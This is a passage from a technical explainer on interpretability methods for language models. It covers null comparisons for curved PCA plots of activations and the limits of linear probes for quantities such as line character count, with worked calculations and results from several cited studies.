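The plots need the same caution, because a random walk produces curves much like the helix and more complicated twist in the plots of Haiku's means. On components 1 to 3, the random walk forms a smooth, twisted arc. Components 4 to 6 complete two, two and a half, and three cycles over the range, so together they form a much more tangled curve.

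### The fitted period of 155 characters

The means do not complete a full turn. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average step is 1.94°, so 149 steps add up to about 289°. At that rate, a full turn would take 186 characters. The fitted line gives a period of 154.7 characters because a least-squares fit gives more weight to the steps in the middle of the range, where the angle changes faster. Two reasonable ways of calculating the period from the same means therefore differ by 31 characters.

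For a random walk, the first two coordinates are proportional to cos θ and ½ cos 2θ, with θ rising from 0° to 180° over the range. The point turns through about 233° around the origin. A straight line fitted to its angle has a period of about 1.23 times the range and an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. With 150 values, the fitted period is about 184 characters, although a random walk has no period. Llama's fit also has an R² of 0.98. GPT-2, the weakest of the four models that T-Tech fitted, has a period of 177 and an R² of 0.89.

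The three stronger models turn further than the random walk by this measure, so their means are not simply random walks. Even so, a period roughly equal to the sampled range cannot reveal a learned oscillation, because the pattern never repeats within that range. With 300 values, the random walk would give a period of about 368. A researcher can test whether the period depends on the range by keeping the 150-character lines and running PCA on only the counts below 100. The activations stay the same, so a learned period should remain near 155, while one caused by the range should shrink. Fourier spikes in number embeddings differ because a period of 10 repeats many times within the range.

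### Ringing and the packing of many values

Gurnee and colleagues offer a more specific argument than the smoothness of the curve. They computed the cosine similarity between the mean activations for every pair of character counts. Similarity is high for neighbouring counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts even further apart. They call this pattern ringing, after the ripples that appear in signal processing when a filter removes the high frequencies from a sharp peak. The similarities between the weight vectors of their probes, and between the directions of the ten count features, follow the same pattern.

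Gurnee and colleagues start from an ideal arrangement of unit vectors on a ring, in which each vector is similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to all the others. This is easy to achieve with 150 dimensions, but the model has far fewer available for the count, so they ask which vectors in five dimensions come closest to the ideal table of similarities. The closest fit by squared error comes from keeping only the table's five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

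On a ring, those five are a constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. A narrow peak has almost equal Fourier coefficients at low frequencies, so for an angle d between two values the similarity becomes approximately

(1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5

This is 1 when d is zero and falls to zero at 72°. It reaches −0.25 near 104°, returns to zero at 144°, and rises to 0.2 at 180°, the opposite side of the ring. The discarded fast waves would cancel these ripples. In a three-dimensional plot, the same truncation makes the ring wavy, an effect the paper calls rippling.

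To check that ringing does not depend on calculating eigenvectors, Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 particles on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Each particle attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side in the sequence and repels all the others. The particles settle into a rippled closed curve, and the similarities between them show two rings. With more dimensions or a narrower zone of attraction, the curve bends more and the ringing becomes stronger. In three dimensions, the curve resembles the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues note that Modell and colleagues had found curves of this shape for colours, dates and years. Gurnee and colleagues also found them for the rows and columns of large tables.

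The packing is optimal only relative to a target that the researchers chose. Training rewards a language model for predicting tokens, which does not explicitly require vectors that are similar to six neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. The researchers argue that the need to count accurately in limited room pushes the model toward such vectors. Changes across the first few layers, where the model is refining its count, support this argument, because the similarity peaks sharpen and the ringing grows with them, as the construction predicts. The smaller subspace for the characters remaining is also consistent with the argument.

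Ringing also distinguishes Haiku's means from a plain random walk. In a long, high-dimensional walk, the dot product between two centred positions falls steadily as they move apart. Once negative, it never becomes positive again, whereas Haiku's similarities do. This comparison is valid only for complete mean vectors, because projecting the means onto a few principal components removes the fast waves and can create ringing in any smooth sequence, including a random walk.

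### Curves inherited from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace curves of this kind to the text that models learn from. They begin with word embedding models such as word2vec, which assign one vector to each word and learn only from how often words appear near each other. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which words i and j occur together, the relevant quantity is

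Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance would produce. Earlier work by Karkada and other colleagues had shown that these models learn the top eigenvectors of M, so the geometry of the word vectors follows from the co-occurrence table.

The central assumption is that M depends only on the distance between two words along some underlying scale. January and February should then occur together about as often as November and December. For months, M restricted to the twelve names is a circulant matrix, and the first proposition in the paper is the result for a ring, with Fourier waves as the principal components. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially for both months and years. With positions scaled to run from −1 to 1 and a decay length σ, a wave of frequency k then has an amplitude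 of

√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

Because months repeat, only whole numbers of cycles fit. A range of years has two ends, so its frequencies are not whole multiples of one another and the vectors form an open curve. Another proposition shows that a linear probe can recover the position from the first r components. For a one-dimensional quantity, the bound on the probe's squared error falls roughly as 1/r.

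These formulas match the vectors for months and years both in word embeddings (word2vec) trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. Word2vec's vectors for years form rippled curves even though it has no layers that could use a curve and no line breaks to predict. Ripples can therefore appear without any later computation that uses them.

Karkada and colleagues then removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table. With 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, although the plot left out the ambiguous word "May". They explain that many other words are seasonal and so fix the positions of the months indirectly. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but the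 words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The test shows that the geometry is a collective effect of the vocabulary. However, they changed only the table behind a word embedding model and did not train a language model on altered text.

Karkada and colleagues use the same exponential similarity for years that Diaconis and colleagues solved for the House votes, and the two sets of frequencies coincide when σ = 2. As σ grows, the waves approach those of a random walk. A PCA plot of a language model's representations of years that fits the theory therefore also fits a sequence of vectors that drifts at random. Researchers can distinguish the theory from mere smoothness more easily if they measure the co-occurrence table first and use it to predict the amplitudes.

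*Group-invariant statistics determine embedding geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and tests it on the chords in Bach's chorales. The statistics of the 24 major and minor chords stay roughly the same when all the chords are transposed or inverted. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles of equal radius, one for major chords and one for minor. The learned chord vectors match this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Smoothness along a sequence would not predict this arrangement, so the match is better evidence that the geometry comes from the data than another circle of months would be.

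### Telling the accounts apart

The packing, inheritance and smoothness explanations can all be true of the same curve. Text statistics might determine how similar the vectors for two years are, a shortage of dimensions might cut off the fast waves, and PCA would display the slow waves that remain. Smoothness explains why the plot looks as it does, but not why the model's vectors form a smooth sequence. Packing and inheritance are two possible explanations for that, and some of their predictions differ.

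Inheritance in its present form has difficulty explaining the character count. Karkada and colleagues' theory covers words that each have a fixed place on a scale, but the same word can appear 10 or 100 characters into a line. No word embedding contains the current count, so the model has to compute it from the preceding tokens. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover such effects of context. In their example, a prompt that makes clear that "May" is a month causes the arrangement of the months to become more circular from layer to layer. An account of the count based on text statistics would have to explain how training on wrapped lines leads to this computation.

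Whether a linear map can slide the curve along itself is more informative than the curve's shape. Some attention heads in Haiku effectively do this to the count curve, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A set of Fourier waves allows this because shifting a cosine gives a mixture of the cosine and sine at the same frequency. Gurnee and colleagues note that the curves in their particle simulation generally do not allow it. The first six components of a random walk do not allow it exactly either, since each is a cosine without its matching sine. Such a map therefore favours a regular arrangement of waves over an arbitrary packing or an arbitrary smooth path. It does not identify what caused the arrangement, since inherited Fourier waves on a ring would allow the same map.

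Departures from perfect symmetry can also help researchers compare explanations. The count features in Haiku cover wider ranges at higher counts, an effect called dilation, so similarity depends on the counts themselves as well as the distance between them. A construction from pure Fourier waves omits this effect and explains up to 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components. Neither the random walk nor the symmetric version of the packing argument predicts dilation. Inheritance could predict it if the training text contained the same asymmetry, which researchers could measure.

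The most direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on different text. Removing line-wrapped documents from the training data should weaken or eliminate the count curve under either theory, because the model would have neither the statistics of line lengths nor a need to track the count. To distinguish the theories, a better design would keep a quantity's statistics fixed while changing how precisely the model has to distinguish its values. The packing theory predicts sharper similarity peaks and stronger ringing when more precision is needed, while the inheritance theory predicts little change.

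### Null comparisons for a new curve

A researcher with a new PCA plot can start by simulating a random walk with as many positions as the quantity has values. They can add noise like that in the per-value means, then run the same analysis on the walk and the real data. They can also try several levels of momentum in the walk and compare the variance of each component, since a total over six components hides most of the differences.

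A closer match uses the measured similarities. The researcher averages G(v, w) over all pairs the same distance apart, which gives a matrix that depends only on distance, and sets any negative eigenvalues to zero. Multiplying a square root of this matrix by a large matrix of independent random numbers produces artificial means with approximately those similarities. If their plot looks like the original, the curve gives no evidence of anything beyond how similarity changes with distance, and that function is the result to report. Dilation, sudden breaks and special values would show up as differences between the two plots.

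Shuffling the labels is a weaker control. Storan and colleagues compared the word vectors for months with the predicted circles and obtained an average cosine similarity of 0.96, against 0.35 after shuffling the months. This rules out a chance match between the labels and the geometry. But shuffling also destroys the similarity between neighbours, so almost any smooth closed sequence would match the predicted circles better before shuffling than after. A test for more than smoothness needs a comparison sequence that is also smooth.

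Small components need a separate check for noise. The researcher can randomly split the tokens for each value into two halves, find the principal components from one half, and plot the means of the other half on them. A wave that comes from noise in the averages will not reappear in the second half. A wave that reappears is a stable property of the activations, but it may still be a harmonic that any smooth sequence would have.

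Running the same text through an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, can show how much of the curve is due to training. Attention in the untrained copy still mixes information from earlier tokens into each activation, and neighbouring positions in a line share most of those tokens. The averages may therefore change smoothly with the count even without any training.

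## Linear probes for quantities that lie on a curve

Linear probes measure how precisely a value can be read from a single activation. PCA of per-value means doesn't measure this, because it shows only how the averages are arranged. Researchers train a probe on labelled activations and score it on held-out ones, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit noise in its training data. A probe's outputs are weighted sums of the activation's coordinates. Depending on the design, they predict the number itself, a score for each possible value, or a periodic function of the number, such as a sine.

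### Regression to the number

The simplest probe predicts the value v from the activation x as

v̂ = w · x + b

Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise

Σ (v − w · x − b)² + α|w|²

where the sum runs over the training tokens. The penalty α keeps the weights small, which matters when an activation has thousands of correlated coordinates. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ (v − v̂)² / Σ (v − v̄)²

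where v̄ is the average value. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

A linear probe measures the activation along one direction, so variation perpendicular to that direction doesn't affect its output. A high R² therefore shows that the value can be decoded, but not that the activations lie along that direction. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear regression to Claude 3.5 Haiku's residual stream after layer 1 and got an R² of 0.985 for the character count. They warn that this fit does not mean the model represents the count along a single line, and they went on to find a curve that occupies about six dimensions.

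### How straight a semicircle looks

A short calculation shows how little a good linear fit says about shape. Suppose that the values are spread evenly along half a circle, so that the activation for t is (cos t, sin t) with t between 0 and π, and that there is no noise. The sine is symmetric about the middle of the range, so it has no correlation with t and the best probe gives it no weight. The cosine has variance 1/2 and a covariance of −2/π with t, and t itself has variance π²/12. Therefore

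R² = (2/π)² / (½ × π²/12) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

On a full circle, where t runs from −π to π, the probe predicts t from the sine instead, and R² falls to 6/π², or about 0.61. The table adds two other arcs and the score for predicting the activation from t.

| Part of the circle | R² for t from the activation | R² for the activation from t |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| Half | 0.986 | 0.83 |
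| Three quarters | 0.904 | 0.60 |
| Whole | 0.608 | 0.30 |

Haiku's 0.985 is close to the semicircle's 0.986 by coincidence. Haiku's curve is not a semicircle, its activations are noisy, and low counts are more common than high ones in the wrapped prose because they occur at every line width. The comparison shows only that a curve can bend strongly and still produce a score this high.

Shapes other than circles can also give an R² of 0.986. The first principal component of a long random walk is half a cosine wave, so a probe using only this component would recover the position along the walk with the same R² of 96/π⁴. The second component adds nothing, by symmetry, and the third raises R² to 0.998. If individual activations scatter little around their means, almost any sequence that drifts steadily in one direction will give a good linear fit.

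The errors are more informative than the score. If the semicircle represents counts from 0 to 150, the best linear prediction for count c is

75 − 60.8 cos(πc/150)

This prediction rises only from 14.2 to 15.5 between counts 0 and 10, but by 1.27 per character near the middle of the range. A plot of the average prediction against the true count would show the bend. A straight plot would not prove that the representation is straight, because a linear probe can recover position along a helix from the helix's axis alone.

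### Predicting the activation from the value

The table's last column corresponds to a test in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026). They fit the activation as a linear function of the known quantity and measure the reverse R², the share of the activation's variance that the fit explains. For a quantity measured by one number, the reverse R² can't exceed the first principal component's share of the variance.

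A simulation with two hidden numbers demonstrated the difference. A fixed set of 256 random waves turned the numbers into the input of a small network with 1,024 output features. One version of the network kept its random initial weights, and the other was trained to make the two numbers linearly readable. An ordinary linear probe recovered the numbers almost perfectly from either version, but the reverse R² was 0.99 for the network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 0.2 for the random one. The trained features lay on a plane, and the random features lay on a saddle. Without the penalty, the trained network's reverse R² fell to 0.78, although its ordinary R² was still 1.000.

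A low reverse score can have causes other than curvature. Kutluozen and colleagues designed the test to find out whether the chosen quantities dominate a representation, and anything else in the activation also lowers the score. For a character count in a language model, the score would be close to zero whatever the shape of the count's representation, because the word and the topic account for most of the variance. Applying the test to the mean activation for each value avoids most of this problem. The reverse R² of these means is 1 only if they are evenly spaced along a straight line.

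### Adding waves on a ring

The full circle's score of 0.61 is low because the probe has only one wave to work with. Karkada and colleagues calculated how far further waves improve it. Their proof concerns values evenly spaced on a ring, so the principal components are Fourier waves. The best linear probe on the first r components reproduces as much of the straight line v = v as those waves can build up, which is its truncated Fourier series. For a large number of values, their exact formula becomes

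R² = (6/π²) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/H²)

where H is the number of frequencies included, each of which takes two components.

| Frequencies | Components | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.608 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.827 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.890 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.942 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.985 |

On a ring, the squared error of a linear probe on r components falls only as about 1/r, because smooth waves approximate a jump badly. The prediction has to jump where the highest and lowest values meet on the ring. A ring would need about 80 components to match the score of Haiku's probe. The count curve is open, which makes the task much easier. For example, the error falls as 1/r³ on the components of a random walk.

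Karkada and colleagues tested their prediction on word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they trained an unpenalised regression on 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on the rest. They report that the error fell at the predicted rate as they added components, until the probe had as many components as training years and began to overfit. The proof for rings does not strictly cover this case, because a range of years has two ends.

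### One class per value

The second design treats each value as a separate category. It has a weight vector w and an offset b for every value, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v | x) = exp(w_v · x + b_v) / Σ exp(w_u · x + b_u)

where the sum runs over all the values u. Gurnee and colleagues trained such a probe with 150 classes, one for each character count. After layer 1 its root mean squared error was 5 characters. An R² of 0.985 would correspond to an error of 5.3 characters if all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, so the classifier is not obviously more precise than the regression.

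What it adds is 150 weight vectors that researchers can compare with one another. PCA on these vectors gave six components that hold 82% of their variance. *Linear Spatial World Models* explains why the weights should trace the same kind of curve as the activations. According to *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), a trained weight vector is approximately proportional to the difference between the mean activation for its own class and the mean for all the others. With K equally common values and an overall mean m, that difference is

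μ(v) − μ_rest = K/(K − 1) × (μ(v) − m)

The right-hand side is the centred per-value mean multiplied by the same constant for every value, so PCA of the weights would give the same plot as PCA of the means.

This holds best when individual activations scatter equally in all directions. If the scatter is Gaussian with the same covariance matrix S at every value, standard discriminant analysis gives weights of S⁻¹μ(v), apart from a vector common to all classes, so noisy directions count for less. Multiplying by S⁻¹ can stretch or flatten a curve but cannot bend a straight line. Weights that need several components are therefore evidence that the means do not lie on a line, once training noise has been ruled out. The stretching may help explain why six components hold 82% of the variance of Haiku's probe weights but 95% of the variance of its means, though the two figures also come from different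 layers.

A classifier's accuracy is as uninformative about shape as R² is. If the activation is a single number x equal to the value, a linear classifier can give each candidate value v the score vx − v²/2, which is highest for the v nearest to x. The classifier can therefore distinguish every value on a straight line, and its weight vectors will all point along that line. The alternative is to train a separate yes-or-no probe for each value. On a straight line, the output of such a probe can only rise or only fall, so it cannot pick out a value in the middle.

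The responses of Haiku's 150 probes rule out a representation in which the counts lie on a straight line. On average, each probe responds most strongly to tokens at its own count, with smaller rises and dips (ringing) on either side of that peak. A probe's response is a weighted sum of activations, so it could not rise, fall and rise again along a straight line. The peaks also get wider at higher counts (dilation).

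Gurnee and colleagues also applied the trained probes to parts of an activation. They summed the outputs of five attention heads in the first layer and took the count whose probe responded most strongly as the estimate. These estimates had an R² of 0.93, which rose to 0.97 with eleven heads from the first two layers.

### Weights and activations can differ in shape

Class probes also work for quantities that are not given by any single token. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. They trained a probe to identify the distribution's mean, which was one of nine values from 300 to 700. Its accuracy on held-out activations rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. Weight vectors for neighbouring means were similar, and interpolating between the vectors for 300 and 400 approximated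 the one for 350 well. Weight vectors for unrelated categories, such as cats and horses, would not vary smoothly in this way.

Sarfati and colleagues also found that a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the range, which they attribute to curvature. This is weaker evidence of curvature than the smooth weights. A fixed boundary between 300 and 350 puts 600 and 650 on the same side, so the probe would fail on that pair even if the activations lay on a straight line. Refitting the threshold for each pair while keeping the direction would remove this alternative explanation.

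The geometry of a linear probe's weights describes how to read a quantity from the activations, not where the activations lie. Suppose the activations lie on a helicoid, a surface like a spiral ramp, but the class depends only on position along one axis. All the weight vectors then point in the same direction, so a plot of the weights alone would show a straight line even though the surface is curved.

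### Sines and cosines

Neither of these designs tests for a particular period. Besides a roughly linear trend in GPT-J's activations for integers, Kantamneni and Tegmark found waves of period 2, 5 and 10. The period-2 wave distinguishes odd from even numbers, and the period-10 wave depends on the last digit. A regression that predicts the number would miss these waves almost entirely, because a wave that repeats many times has almost no correlation with the number.

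A Fourier probe is a pair of linear probes for a chosen period T, trained so that

w_s · x + b_s ≈ sin(2πv/T)

w_c · x + b_c ≈ cos(2πv/T)

The two outputs are the coordinates of a point whose angle gives the remainder of v after division by T. When T is 2, the sine is zero for every integer v, so only the cosine carries information.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, trained these probes on a Llama model for every period from 1 to 150. The prompts were sums of two numbers between 1 and 199, and the probes read the answer from the last token before the model produced it. From about layer 15, R² was high at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. It was also high at longer periods, but spread over many neighbouring ones. The limited range of answers explains at least some of that spread. Between 2 and 398, a wave of period 100 completes about four cycles and one of period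 110 about 3.6, so the two are hard to tell apart.

Feucht and colleagues plotted the two outputs against each other and got a circle, but any accurate Fourier probe will produce one because its targets lie on a circle. The plot therefore adds no evidence beyond the probe's score, and the score can also mislead when the period T is long. The semicircle calculation, applied in reverse, shows that if the activations lie on a straight line and T is twice the range of values, a linear probe predicts the cosine with an R² of 0.986 but cannot predict the sine at all. Researchers should therefore report the cosine and sine scores separately and rely mainly on periods that repeat several times within the range.

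Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, combined waves with the classifier design. Their probe has 1,000 classes, for the integers from 0 to 999, but the score for each class has to follow a set of sine waves:

score(v) = Σ aⱼ sin(φⱼ + fⱼv) (uⱼ · x)

Training sets the amplitude a, phase φ and frequency f of each wave, as well as the direction u that the probe reads from the activation. The probe can use these waves to compute a weight vector for a number that is missing from its training data, whereas an ordinary classifier cannot learn one.

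Štefánik and colleagues could therefore test the probe on numbers left out of its training, in sentences about subjects such as cooking and medicine. They compared several probe designs across the layers of six open models. Their probe and an earlier sinusoidal one were more than 90% accurate in most cases, and fell below 80% mainly in the first and last layers. Accuracy on left-out numbers is better evidence for regular waves than accuracy on training numbers, because the left-out numbers have to lie where the waves predict.

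They also left out one weekday or month at a time. The probe identified 6 of the 7 weekdays and 11 of the 12 months in every model. It failed only on the first item in the list, and when they reversed the order, it failed on the new first item. They suspect a blind spot at the value zero. That seems more likely than a gap in the circle, which should have caused errors at both ends of the list.

### Probe scores and explained variance in open models

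T-Tech fitted a regression for the character count at every layer of seven open models. The table gives each model's best score and, for the same layer, the variance among the per-value means that three principal components explain.

| Model | Best probe R² | Variance of means in components 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.791 | 97.1% |
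| Pythia-160m | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

GPT-2 is lowest on both measures. Among the other six models, the order by explained variance is almost exactly the reverse of the order by probe score. Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show that high explained variance in the means does not imply a high probe score.

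Scatter around the means probably explains much of Gemma-3-4B's low score. All the lines in this experiment are about 150 characters long, so the counts are spread almost evenly. Even a full circle without noise would then give an R² of 0.61, and an open curve would normally do better, so bending of this kind cannot bring the score down to 0.491 on its own. A researcher could check this by regressing the count on the first few principal components of the means. If that fit is nearly perfect, the loss comes from the scatter of single activations around their means. The number of components has to be small, because a regression with thousands of coordinates can fit 150 means perfectly whatever their shape.

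Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, prove that well-separated means do not guarantee an accurate probe. Their construction represents each number by a combination of its last digit and its remaining digits:

embedding = A × (last digit) + B × (remaining digits)

The spread between the averages for the ten last digits depends only on A. Increasing B mixes the individual numbers together until no linear probe can identify the last digit much better than chance.

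The same thing happened when a transformer was trained on the same text as an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. In the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999, the LSTM had a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer. Nevertheless, a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer and stayed at chance on the LSTM, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 100. When numbers were grouped by last digit, the ratio of variance between groups to variance within them, along the direction that best separated the groups, was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM.

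A model with a low regression score can still be good at the task. Gemma-3-4B has a much lower R² than Pythia-160m, but models in the Gemma-3 family predict between 63.9% and 75.1% of newlines correctly, far more than Pythia-160m does. Gemma-3-4B may store the count in a form that a single regression captures poorly.

### Choosing what to probe for

All these designs need a label for every token, so the researcher has to guess the right quantity first. Gurnee and colleagues' first attempts, made partly to test whether they could do without sparse features, failed for this reason. They didn't know which quantity to look for or at which tokens, and they also started with regressions to a single number.

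A probe for the wrong quantity can partly succeed. In text wrapped at widths from 15 to 150, a token 140 characters into a line must be in a wide line, so the character count carries some information about the width. If each width contributes the same amount of text, a regression on the count alone would predict the width with an R² of about 0.37. A researcher could mistake this for a weak representation of line width at every token. Similarly, if linear probes can read two quantities from the same activation, adding their weights gives a probe for the sum, whether or not the model ever computes it.

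Sparse features gave the researchers better candidates. They traced which features contributed to the newline prediction in the "aluminum" prompt and found two on the word "called" that respond to overlapping ranges of the character count. They then averaged every feature's activity by character count, which revealed the family of ten. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines, and reading examples of text that activated them did not make the differences clear. Their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on synthetic text with known character counts and line widths.

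T-Tech knew the quantity in advance, so it could start with probes. When it then looked for sparse features in the open models, it used the labels again, selecting the features whose average activity varied most with position. Automatically generated descriptions of those features often sounded plausible but left out their role in tracking position.

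## Why a high probe score can mislead

A probe can score highly on training data with random labels, and on new data from an untrained network. A high score can therefore mislead researchers, who often take it as evidence that a model has learned to represent a quantity.

### Memorisation and token identity

Bassi and Tomar trained linear probes on 4,000 activations for each quantity and tested them on 1,000 others. For bracket depth, the probes were at least 99% accurate on the training data but only 53% to 57% accurate on the test data, where guessing would give about 9%. For numeric magnitude, they used ridge regression, and R² fell from above 0.93 on the training data to 0.54 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.69 in Qwen3-4B on the test data. These are the scores at the best layers. Deeper in Gemma-2-9B, the test R² was negative, so the probe did worse than always predicting the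 average.

A high training score is weak evidence when activations have thousands of coordinates. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304, so a linear boundary could almost certainly separate 4,000 of them even if their yes-or-no labels were random. This works for nearly any labelling when there are clearly fewer than two points per dimension. An unpenalised regression on d coordinates unrelated to the target reaches a training R² of about d/N on N points. With 4,000 points, that is 0.58 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.90 for Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584 coordinates. A ridge penalty lowers these figures, but a large part of a training R² of 0.93 could still come from fitting noise.

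Bassi and Tomar attribute the drop for bracket depth to token identity. Some bracket characters are more common at certain depths, so a probe can predict depth partly from the character, and this shortcut fails on tokens where the correlation differs. This explanation seems incomplete, because the same bracket occurs at many depths and its identity alone could not give 99%. The shortcut should also work about equally well on training and test tokens if they come from similar text. Memorisation is the more likely reason for the drop, though the shortcut may account for some of the 53% to 57% that remained. A baseline that predicts depth from the token alone would show how much.

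### Baselines that see only the input

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) used baselines of this kind on 16 open models in *Character Information in Language Models*. One task was to count how often a given letter occurs in a word. They kept the test words out of the training data and compared each probe's score with a floor, the best score among several predictors that use only simple properties of the word and the letter.

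With three worked examples in the prompt, the probes for the letter count beat the floor set by surface clues in only 2 of the 16 models, because of how the questions were sampled. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so length alone predicted the count with 44% accuracy, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common count. When the researchers balanced the lengths, the floor was still 61%, because the letter itself and the number of repeated letters in the word were also clues. For example, about half of the questions with three occurrences asked about "e". When the researchers also removed those clues, the floor fell to 40%, and the probes beat it in 14 models, by up to 26 percentage points.

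The choice of baseline also changed a conclusion about the last letter of a word. Probes could decode this letter at the end of a prompt that asked for it, and apparently also at the end of a neutral sentence containing the word. The neutral sentence retained half of the signal when the baseline was guessing the most common letter, but none when the baseline was the floor.

A probe for line character count can use a similar shortcut, because the count rises almost in step with the number of tokens since the last newline. Suppose tokens average 4.5 characters with a standard deviation of 2.5, and their lengths are independent. The character count after k tokens then has a variance of 6.25k. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, the number of tokens alone predicts the character count with an R² of about 0.94. T-Tech's best score in an open model was 0.868, which is below this rough baseline,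 so the scores alone do not show that these models track characters rather than tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score of 0.985 is above the baseline.

### Control tasks

A probe can do well on new tokens by memorising words, since most words in a test set also occur in the training set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can gain this way. Their real task was to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an LSTM language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label every time the word occurred. A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

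| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do almost equally well on the real task, but the large MLP does nearly as well on random labels. The MLP's accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe also memorises a lot. Training on fewer examples or penalising large weights could raise selectivity, but dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not consistently raise it.

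Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its probe scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, because activations contain the word's identity, which is all the control task requires. Control tasks are also most useful for labels that depend mainly on the word.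 They are less informative about a character count, because the same word can occur anywhere in a line.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Suppose that two people have the same activations but only one of them, the sender, has the labels. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a model, which costs log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both people then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block in fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels are left. The total length is

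L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and yᵢ₊₁ and xᵢ₊₁ are the labels and activations of the next block. If a simple rule connects the activations to the labels, the probe learns it early and the code is short. If the probe has to memorise the label of each word, the code is long even when the final accuracy is high.

On ELMo's first layer, an MLP with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% accurate on random ones. The code lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. For ELMo's input vectors, which do not depend on context, accuracy was higher on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random labels still had the longer code (302 kilobits against 173). Code length can be used unchanged with a classifier that has one class per character count, whereas a regression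 would first need a probability distribution for its errors.

### Shuffled labels

For a quantity measured by a number, researchers can shuffle the target values and train the probe again. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, did this ten times for each task and reported

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real targets) / (average error on the shuffled targets)

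This is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for a probe no better than the control, and negative for a worse one.

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) tested whether small language models had learned which shape goes with which noun, using 100 shuffles of the labels as a control. A probe picked the correct shape out of ten with 99.2% accuracy, against 11.5% for shuffled labels, which rules out a lucky fit. The control was also meant to exclude a probe that merely recognises each noun. It can do this only if all examples of a noun still share a label after the shuffle, because otherwise such a probe would also fail on the shuffled labels. The models stayed at chance when they had to extend the pattern to new nouns.

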